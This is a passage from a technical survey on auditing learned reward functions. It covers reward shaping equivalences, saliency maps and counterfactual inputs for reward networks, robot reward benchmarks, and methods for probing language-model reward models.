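Jenner and Gleave knew that their ground truths were simple, so they could attribute the noise to learning. In real use, an auditor who finds a complicated result can't tell without other evidence whether the reward is wrong or people's preferences are complicated. An error that shaping can't remove may also be too small to change which policy is best. Jenner and Gleave did not train new policies on these rewards to check whether this was so.

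### Equivalent rewards can train different policies

Shaping keeps the ranking of policies but can make a good policy easier or harder to find. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shaping with $\Phi$ has the same effect on a tabular learner as using $\Phi$ as its initial estimate of each state's value. Learning is faster if that estimate is good and slower if the learner has to correct a bad one.

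In the Goal experiment, one shaped version rewards the agent for approaching the goal, and another rewards it for moving away and makes up the loss later. The two look alike after preprocessing, but a learner with limited training could do well with the first and fail with the second. An auditor who has approved the readable version has therefore not checked whether the reward used in training will guide a policy to the goal.

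People reading a reward and agents learning from it also need different things. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a method that makes rewards as informative as possible for the agent while limiting how many are non-zero. By the method's measure, shaping with the optimal value function is most informative, and the resulting reward usually gives feedback at almost every step. Preprocessing for sparsity removes that feedback, which does no harm if the auditor reads the sparse version and trains the agent on the original.

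### Larger classes of equivalent rewards

A larger class of transformations gives the search more rewards to choose from. If the class includes S'-redistribution, a reward of 5 for a left turn onto a clear road and 0 for a left turn into a queue can be rewritten as 4 for every left turn. This is simpler, but it is equivalent to the original only while four in five left turns lead to a clear road.

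Jenner and Gleave hope that partial knowledge of the environment could justify a larger class without that drawback, but a result in *Calculus on MDPs* limits this hope. Ng and colleagues had shown that potential shaping is the only added term that is safe for every reward when nothing is known about the dynamics. Jenner and colleagues prove that this remains true when some transitions are known to be impossible, as long as the agent could have separate actions for reaching different next states. Knowing that a robot can't teleport therefore means the auditor can skip the rewards for teleporting, but it adds no new way to simplify the rest. Justifying a larger class would require more specific knowledge, such as the actual transition probabilities.

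### Do people understand preprocessed rewards better?

Jenner and Gleave judged readability by looking at plots. They report that preprocessed rewards are often much easier to understand, but they did not test this by asking people to interpret them. Later papers mention the method without testing it further. Nyanhongo and colleagues cite it as a way to remove shaping before evaluating a reward, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists it as a way to evaluate reward models. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published user study of preprocessing.

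Such a study would not be hard to design. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four tests of whether a person understands a reward:

- describing in their own words what the robot bases its decisions on
- picking the relevant features from a list and weighting them
- choosing the better of several trajectories
- demonstrating the best behaviour, with a score based on regret

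The last two suit preprocessing better. Equivalent rewards can use different features or weight them differently, so questions about features have no single right answer, but the best behaviour is the same under every equivalent reward.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested other ways to present rewards to people. It found that rewards with more features were harder for people to understand and increased their workload. Showing people the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Abstractions, which combine several features into one, were the next most effective and reduced the workload when the reward was complex. These results indirectly support simplifying a reward before showing it, although having fewer features is not the same as having fewer non-zero transitions.

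Even specialists struggle with rewards that nobody has obscured. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a small task about hunger and thirst. They did this both with and without a score for how closely each function's ranking of trajectories matched a person's ranking. With the score, they chose functions that trained good policies at a 41% higher rate, and 82% of them preferred having it. Potential shaping does not change the score when the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states, so an auditor could use it on a shaped reward without preprocessing. However, the score requires human rankings, and it measures how far a reward's rankings differ from people's without showing which transitions are responsible.

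## What do saliency maps and counterfactual inputs show about a reward network?

An auditor can plot a preprocessed reward for a ten-by-ten grid, but a reward that takes images as input has far too many possible inputs to plot. It is more practical to ask which parts of an input the reward depends on, and Michaud and colleagues use two tools to find out. A *saliency map* marks the parts of one input that affect the output most, which suggests a hypothesis about the rule the network has learned. The auditor can then test that hypothesis with a *counterfactual input*, which is an input changed in one chosen respect. Saliency maps give a quick overview, while counterfactual inputs take more work but give a more detailed answer.

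### Gradients and blurring

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the reward with respect to its inputs:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial (s,a,s')}$$

The gradient gives one number per input value, measuring how fast the reward changes as that value increases slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate it with the linear function $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1,w_2)$. In a neural network, the gradient varies from input to input and describes only the effect of small changes. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 once a pixel is more than half bright, the gradient at a dark pixel is zero, even though that pixel decides the output.

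*Occlusion* makes a larger change to the image. It blurs one region at a time and records how much the predicted reward changes. Blurring removes information about an object's exact position and, if the input contains several video frames, its motion.

The better method depends on the size of the relevant features. In a simple gridworld, an object can be a single pixel, so the gradient is easy to read. In a video game, an object covers a block of pixels and changing one of them may have no effect, so a blur about as wide as the object is more informative. Michaud and colleagues also tried several more elaborate methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, but these performed poorly on their reward networks.

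### A gridworld reward that penalises visible goals

In CoinFlipGoal, a gridworld from Michaud and colleagues, the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward should be 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent hides the goal by covering it, so the intended rule needs both $s$, which shows where the goal was, and $s'$, which shows whether the agent is now there. Michaud and colleagues fitted a network to the true rewards on an expert's transitions.

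The gradient was much larger for the pixels of $s'$ than for those of $s$, so the network was very unlikely to be using the intended rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise. This shortcut gives the right answer throughout CoinFlipGoal, where the goal disappears only when the agent covers it. They then made three inputs by hand for which the two rules give different outputs.

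| Counterfactual input | Intended reward | Guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The input with two goals also rules out another shortcut that uses only $s'$, which is to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in either corner. The input with many goals shows that the guess was not quite right. The network penalises visible goals rather than simply switching between 0 and 1, and more goals can push the output far below zero. The saliency map alone could not have shown this, because it gave only the size of the gradient and not its sign.

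Michaud and colleagues then trained policies in a new environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal in each corner. The network's output there was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Even so, policies trained on the learned reward achieved almost the same return as policies trained on the true one.

The equivalences between rewards explain why. If the slightly negative value is −0.1, the learned reward in TwoGoals is 0.1 times the true reward, minus 0.1. Neither the scaling nor the subtracted constant does any harm here. Even if the task ends at the goal, the constant only gives the agent a reason to get there sooner.

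The same reward could fail badly in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that deletes every goal when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would then be about 1 on every later step, wherever the agent stood, so a policy trained on it would head for the object and get a true return of 0. This fault had already appeared in the test with no goal. It is harmless in TwoGoals only because the agent there cannot make both goals disappear.

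### Breakout and Seaquest

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on stacks of four greyscale frames, again using the true reward, which was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, blurring had the most effect around the ball. This is reasonable because the player is about to score when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score display was the most consistently salient region.

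Seaquest and Breakout both display the score, but they update it at different times. In Seaquest, the score changes in the same frame for which the network has to predict the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels have changed. It doesn't need to read the digits or learn anything about the game. In Breakout, the score changes one step later, too late to help with the prediction, so the network has to learn something about the game.

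To test this, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen without retraining the networks. The Breakout network still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. They recommend hiding the score whenever researchers use Atari games to test reward learning.

They also trained policies for 10 million steps on each reward, with and without the score on the screen. The last column shows the learned reward's result as a share of the true reward's.

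| Game | Score display | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

When the score was removed, the learned reward's share rose in Seaquest and fell slightly in Breakout, although the saliency maps had suggested that the removal would hurt the learned reward only in Seaquest. These figures are rough because they have no margins of error, and returns also fell under the true reward without the score. Still, they give no sign that losing its most salient feature made the Seaquest reward worse for training.

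The Breakout result also shows that a reward network can do well on these tests and still produce a weak policy. The network seemed to depend on the right object and passed the test without the score, but the policy trained on it earned less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. The tests do not show why, but the network may have given wrong rewards for a beginner's clumsy play because it had learned only from an expert's.

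### Output sensitivity and policy sensitivity

A saliency map measures *output sensitivity*, or how much the reward changes when the input changes. An auditor ultimately wants to know *policy sensitivity*, or whether that change in reward alters which policies are best. Michaud and colleagues note that one can be large when the other is zero. Rescaling a reward can change every output without changing the best policy. Swapping two nearly equal top rewards hardly changes the output but sends the agent to a different place.

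Potential shaping can also make a saliency map misleading. Suppose a driving reward ignores the dashboard, and we shape it with a potential of 10 times the brightness $x$ of the dashboard's brake light. The added term is $10\gamma x(s')-10x(s)$, so the gradient with respect to the brightness is $10\gamma$ in $s'$ and −10 in $s$. The map would strongly highlight the light, even though the shaping does not change the ranking of policies. The opposite signs are a clue that the effect is only shaping, but an auditor who plots only the size of the gradient will miss it. Preprocessing the reward before computing the map could remove such a term.

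Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because they flag many irrelevant changes along with the important ones. They suggest that EPIC could be a starting point for a better method. An auditor could, for example, erase a feature from a sample of transitions and measure the distance between the rewards before and after. In TwoGoals, an EPIC-style comparison would put the learned reward close to the true one, because they differ mainly by a scale and a constant.

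These methods can miss faults even if they are "conservative." A saliency map describes only the images the auditor puts in, so an auditor could not learn about an object that deletes goals from any map of CoinFlipGoal. Michaud and colleagues worry that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security.

### Are saliency maps explanations?

Most of the evidence against relying on saliency maps comes from research on policies and image classifiers. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation, but only three came with further experiments to support them. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

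Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. A Breakout agent's saliency map highlighted a gap, or tunnel, in the bricks, which seemed to confirm a popular theory that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right, so its salience depended on its position, not just on its being a tunnel.

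In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the score display was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern each time. Enemies also seemed more salient when close to the player, but moving them closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency. The correlations between distance and saliency were between −0.06 and 0.04.

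Atrey and colleagues also object to blurring because it produces images that the game could never generate, and the network's output on such images may not mean much. EPIC has the same problem when it evaluates a reward network on a transition in which a robot teleports across a room. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish explanations.

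Adebayo and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which is whether a map depends on the network at all. They propose two tests:

- Replace the trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it can't reveal anything the network has learned.
- Train another network on shuffled labels. If its maps match the original's, they can't explain how inputs relate to labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in any image without a trained model. Judging maps by eye was unreliable for other methods too. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network were randomized, even though the signed values no longer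 correlated with the original map.

These results support using plain gradients for the gridworld, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion by blurring, the method that produced the Atari maps. An auditor can run both tests on a reward network, using shuffled rewards in place of shuffled labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the result of the random-weights test depends on the data. It trains separate networks to recognise each object in images that contain more than one, such as a digit and a shape. On these tasks, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave clearly different maps for a random network. So a method that fails on one dataset may still work on another. More broadly, saliency methods are hard to test because the correct map is usually unknown.

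Maps of reward networks are open to the same doubts. Michaud and colleagues thought they were the first to apply interpretability methods to reward networks, but *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) had already mapped rewards learned for Atari games. Its Seaquest map highlighted the submarine and nearby enemies, which seems sensible. Its Q\*bert map highlighted various stairs, which the paper describes as hard to interpret. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) found that a Breakout reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks, not on the ball. These networks were trained in different ways, so they may have depended on different things. But highlighting an enemy doesn't show whether being close to it raises or lowers the reward.

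Counterfactual inputs answer part of this criticism because an auditor can use them to test, and possibly refute, a guess about a visible goal. They are also easier to use on a reward than on a policy. To test whether an agent aims at tunnels, an auditor has to watch it over many steps, whereas a reward network only has to be evaluated once, on one transition. The auditor still has to think of the right input, and an input unlike the training data may get an arbitrary reward. Removing the score from Seaquest carries less of this risk than filling a grid with goals, because the game otherwise continues as normal.

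### Counterfactual trajectories

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that automates the search for useful comparisons. It takes part of a trajectory, generates an alternative that starts in the same state, and shows a person both with the average reward of each. For example, if a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2, the reward apparently penalises swerving. The alternative is produced by a sequence of actions, so it is always possible in the environment, which a hand-drawn image may not be.

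Six criteria, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, determine the quality of a pair:

| Criterion | What the method prefers |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown |
| State importance | A start where the choice of action matters |
| Realisticness | An alternative with a high reward, which a trained policy would be likely to produce |
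| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The printed formula for state importance is the entropy of the policy's action distribution. Maximising it would favour states where the policy gives actions similar probabilities, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

Wehner and colleagues compare three ways to generate alternatives to a trajectory. *Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization* builds a search tree from each state of the original. It repeatedly extends a promising branch, completes it with random actions, scores the resulting pair and uses that score to decide where to search next. *Deviate and Continue* makes three moves that depart from the original and then follows the trained policy until a random stopping point. The third method, a baseline, picks the starting state and the actions at random.

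They tested these methods on a reward that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning had inferred from 1,000 expert trajectories. The task takes place in a small burning building, where the true reward is 10 for rescuing each of seven people and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They used a neural network in place of human subjects. It took as input 46 features of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued, and was trained on 800 pairs to predict average rewards and the differences between them. They measured informativeness as the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards on new pairs.

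| | Monte Carlo | Deviate and Continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |

The Monte Carlo pairs were the most informative and the random pairs the least. Across 30 sets of weights for the criteria, the weight on validity was the most strongly linked to informativeness. The weight on sparsity had almost no link, although Wehner and colleagues point out that short examples may matter more for people than for a neural network.

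No correlation exceeded 0.60, which corresponds to a Pearson distance of about 0.45, so the stand-in missed much of what the reward depends on. Wehner and colleagues attribute this partly to the reward, which often differed between situations that looked alike. They studied one reward in one environment and have not shown that the pairs help people. Their experiments measured how well someone could predict the reward but did not test whether that person could find a fault in it.

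These tests also do not address the effect of potential shaping. When two trajectories start in the same state but end in different ones, the potentials of the end states affect the comparison. In the earlier two-state example, where $\gamma=0.5$ and arriving in state 1 earns 1, suppose we shape the reward with a potential of −4 on state 1. A single step from state 0 to state 1 then earns 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, while staying in state 0 earns 0. A person who saw this pair would conclude that the reward discourages entering state 1, although the best policy is still to go there and stay. This problem especially affects short pairs, because they leave out the later rewards that make up for the difference.

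### Learned rewards for robots

Recent work on robots applies the same idea to *vision-language models*, which take both images and text as input. Given a video and an instruction, such a model can score how much of the task the robot completed. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models on 2,831 real-robot episodes, and none did well on all tasks.

Lee and colleagues also used counterfactuals to train better reward models. Most recorded robot episodes are successes, so they kept the video of a success and replaced its instruction with one the robot had not carried out, or had nearly carried out. A model that rewards any competent-looking movement gets these examples wrong. Their 4-billion-parameter model came first in the benchmark, ahead of much larger general models.

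Lee and colleagues found a closer link between outputs and policies than Michaud and colleagues did. In three simulated manipulation tasks, reward models that predicted progress more accurately led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Lee and colleagues used a single score for each episode, which leaves no room for shaping between steps, and trained policies on the same tasks they used to measure accuracy, whereas Michaud and colleagues changed the environment after the network had learned.

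In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) keep the robot's trajectory fixed and reword the goal. Their benchmark has 2,390 trajectories and 21,673 paraphrases. Three language models checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and in a sample they rejected 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators had rejected. Scores run from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the same trajectory received both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) under different wordings.

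| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Switch between action and end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 15% | 19% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 20% | 23% | 26% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

A larger model was not reliably steadier, as the two Qwen models show. Jeung and colleagues attribute the RoboReward models' steadiness to training on scored trajectories. Those models also had an advantage because the benchmark's trajectories come from the same robot datasets as their training examples.

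Jeung and colleagues also had models pick the best of several recorded trajectories. Models with more frequent contradictions in their outputs picked worse trajectories, even when their average error was similar. Here output sensitivity did predict worse choices, probably because changing the wording can reorder the trajectories instead of shifting all their scores equally.

Other researchers try to prevent ambiguity before the reward is learned. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, assuming that people hold steady the features they deliberately control. The robot then describes the uncertain features in words and asks for demonstrations that address them. These requests recovered the intended reward better than random ones. The method could still miss a spurious feature that always accompanies the intended one. If a cup always stands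 beside a laptop, people who keep the robot away from the laptop also keep it away from the cup, so both distances look deliberate.

People usually correct a robot by moving its arm, which changes the arm's distance from everything on the table at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead replay the same arm movement while the person moves an object, so only that object can explain the correction. None of their models trained on arm corrections learned that a laptop mattered and a cup beside it did not. When trained on edits that moved only the laptop, a model given each object's position relative to the gripper learned roughly the right rule, but two models that had to infer these relative positions marked too wide an area as off limits.

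The choice of model therefore matters as well as the data. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The two models that learned relations themselves did better on this test and had almost no error when the cup was closed. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would choose edits that separate objects as cleanly.

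## How are the reward models of language models probed?

When testing a robot's reward function, an auditor can move one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. It is harder to change only one property of a text, because rewriting an answer to make it longer or more polite usually changes other properties too. Auditors of language models' reward functions either correct for these extra changes or avoid rewriting.

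A language model's reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it to preferences with the Bradley-Terry model, which for single scores becomes:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

### Scores are comparable only within a prompt

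Suppose we add a number $b(x)$ to every score, where $b$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer. It cancels in the formula:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+b(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+b(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Adding an offset $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ doesn't change a reward model's predicted preferences, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine $b(x)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of any number of answers. The offset also doesn't affect which policy is best, since the policy chooses the answer but not the prompt. In effect, it is potential shaping in a one-step task.

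Two reward models can therefore agree on every preference and still have very different scores. Before comparing them, an auditor should centre the scores by subtracting each model's average over the same set of answers to each prompt:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x,y_i)$$

The table shows three models' scores for two answers to each of two prompts.

| | Prompt 1, answer A | Prompt 1, answer B | Prompt 2, answer A | Prompt 2, answer B |
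|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 10 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Models 1 and 2 differ only by an offset of 10 on the second prompt, but the correlation between their raw scores is about 0.10. After centring, both have scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, and the correlation is 1. Raw scores can also be strongly correlated when models disagree. Models 2 and 3 favour opposite answers to both prompts, but their raw correlation is 0.98 because both give higher scores to answers to the second prompt. After centring, their correlation is −1.

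*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that offsets also cause problems when developers combine several reward models by taking the lowest or the median score. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 lower than another's, the minimum of the two is always the first model's score. The paper adds a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, which determines the offset.

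The offset does matter if a developer pools answers to many prompts and keeps those with the highest scores, because it then affects which prompts remain. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models for this use and measures how the average scores of 17 released models differ between groups of prompts.

### Why scale matters

Positive scaling is harmless when only expected return counts, but language-model training usually also penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started from. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, the policy $\pi$ maximises

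$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac1\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An offset $b(x)$ multiplies every term for that prompt by the same factor, and $Z_x$ absorbs it. Multiplying $r$ by 10, however, has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 10. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, their scores are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The trained policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. With scores of 10 and 0, it gives that answer 99.995% of the time.

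Released reward models score answers on very different scales. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten models to score the same one-token answers to one prompt. The models' average scores ranged from −30.4 to 16.6, which is harmless by itself. But their standard deviations ranged from less than 0.04 to about 3.5, so with the same $\beta$ some of these models would change a policy far more than others, unless the developers rescaled the scores first. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, so an auditor should also report the spread of each model's centred scores.

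### Rewriting an answer twice

The simplest way to test whether a reward model favours positive sentiment is to compare the average scores of positive and negative answers. But if the negative answers also contain more typos, the difference includes the effect of the typos. It also includes any offsets between prompts if positive answers tend to come from prompts with higher scores.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as an average treatment effect, a term from causal inference:

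$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

$Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of the same answer that differ only in whether they have the attribute. Both answer the same prompt, so the offset cancels. In practice only one version exists, and a language model has to write the other. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the attribute and nothing else, but it also made other changes, such as correcting typos.

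Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original attribute, and compare the two rewrites with each other. For an answer that starts with the attribute, the estimate is

$$R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. For an answer that starts without the attribute, the order of the rewrites is reversed.

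In one test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should have practically no effect on the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. Its first rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so comparing it with the original suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. As they added more typos, the estimates from the simple average and the single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to it.

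Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two conditions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. A rewriter that adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer, and removes them whenever it shortens one, would break the first condition, and the bullet points would count as part of the effect of length. If the attribute is formality, a reward model that penalises typos only in formal answers would break the second condition.

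In another test, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and length as the attribute. The true effect was again about zero, so neither test shows how accurately the method measures a real effect. On released reward models, the method gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the simple averages did. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, which is cheap enough for routine audits. However, nobody can verify that a rewrite changed only what it should have, and Reber and colleagues rely on reading samples.

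### What would flip a preference?

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) looks for changes to the answers that would reverse a reward model's choice between them. This helps explain individual choices, which average effects don't. The changes target 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words and then edits the text around them to make the chosen answer worse or the rejected answer better. An edit that reverses the preference is called a *counterfactual*, and one that doesn't is called a *semifactual*.

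The method found both kinds of reversal, by worsening the chosen answer and by improving the rejected one, in 69% of comparisons from a harmlessness dataset and 80% from a helpfulness dataset. The figure was 33% on a third dataset, where answers were about 800 words long. Methods that changed the text without targeting an attribute never exceeded 26%.

An attribute's *preference flip rate* is the share of comparisons that it reverses. Jiang and colleagues compared these rates for three small reward models. When they worsened chosen answers from the harmlessness dataset, one model was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and sensitivity, and its ranking of the attributes hardly correlated with those of the other two. Only that model's training had included the dataset, which suggests that the method detects real differences.

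For a prompt involving a stranger's phone number, two models both favoured the answer that protected the owner's privacy, so both would have counted as correct on an accuracy test. Making this answer less appropriate, relevant or assertive was enough to reverse one model's preference, while only the edits for sensitivity and informativeness reversed the other's. In another example, a refusal to discuss betting on dog fights scored higher when it was made disrespectful. Jiang and colleagues found similar faults in models with 8 billion parameters.

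A flip rate doesn't depend on the offset or scale of a model's scores, so it is easy to compare between models. But a preference flips only if the edit changes the score by more than the gap between the two answers' scores. A low rate can mean that this gap was large, rather than that the model ignores the attribute. Jiang and colleagues also don't correct for unwanted changes the rewriter makes, so a flip after an edit for assertiveness may be due to one of those instead.

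### Scoring every one-token answer

Rewrites can test only the attributes an auditor thinks of. Christian and colleagues avoided this limitation by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A *token* is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Reward models built on Google's Gemma have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. Because the researchers scored every token, they could be certain which scores were highest and lowest. The prompt is the same for every answer, so its offset can't affect the ranking.

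The ten models' rankings all correlated positively with one another but differed a lot. Of two models from the same developer, one ranked "LOVE" first and the other ranked "freedom" first. The first model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the second's were mostly fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear often in the rejected answers used for training.

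When they then changed the question from the "best thing ever" to the "worst thing ever", the scores did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored poorly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare words with the same emotional tone in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, but in only two for the "best" question.

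The ranking covers every possible answer only when answers are one token long. Most tokens are not sensible answers to the question, and a reward network's scores for stray code may be as arbitrary as scores for physically impossible movements, such as a robot teleporting. The top of the list matters more for training because a policy moves towards high scores. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search method from jailbreaking research. It reproduced the main patterns but can't guarantee finding the highest-scoring answer.

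A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models from which developers had built the reward models. It used word lists from psychology for *agency*, such as "success", and *communion*, such as "friends". Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed across 27 negative versions.

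The same difference was already present in the word probabilities of the original language models. To show how large it was, Christian and colleagues treated one language model as if it were the result of training the other on an unknown reward. Solving the formula for the best policy gives that reward:

$$r(x,y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The paper prints $\beta$ in place of $1/\beta$, which affects only the scale. This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would produce, so the paper weights its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. With a small Gemma model as the starting model and a small Llama model as the resulting model, out of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest implied score and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

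Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early in training but did not close. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and models built on Qwen, from Alibaba, still differed from both at that point. These experiments cover only one pair of values, but they weaken the case for trusting a cluster of similar reward models. If the models share a base, their agreement may reflect the base rather than people's preferences.

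### Looking inside the network

All the methods so far treat the reward model as a black box. Its last step, however, is simple. The network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers $h$, called the hidden state, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r=w^\top h+b$$

Single entries of $h$ rarely mean anything to a person. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild $h$ from a few directions $d_i$ out of a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable idea. If $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, then

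$$r\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)+\text{constant}$$

and $w^\top d_i$ is the amount by which one unit of the feature raises the score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, gives this formula and software for computing it, but lists the experiment itself as future work. The formula describes the score directly only if $h$ is the final hidden state, because later layers can change the effect of a feature found earlier. A feature that is equally active for every answer to a prompt adds only to the offset, so an auditor should look at differences in activity between answers.

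Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to preferences in several ways:

- *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety in a trained reward model and tests them by using them to poison or clean preference data.
- *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a small number of features. It needs only ordinary preference data.
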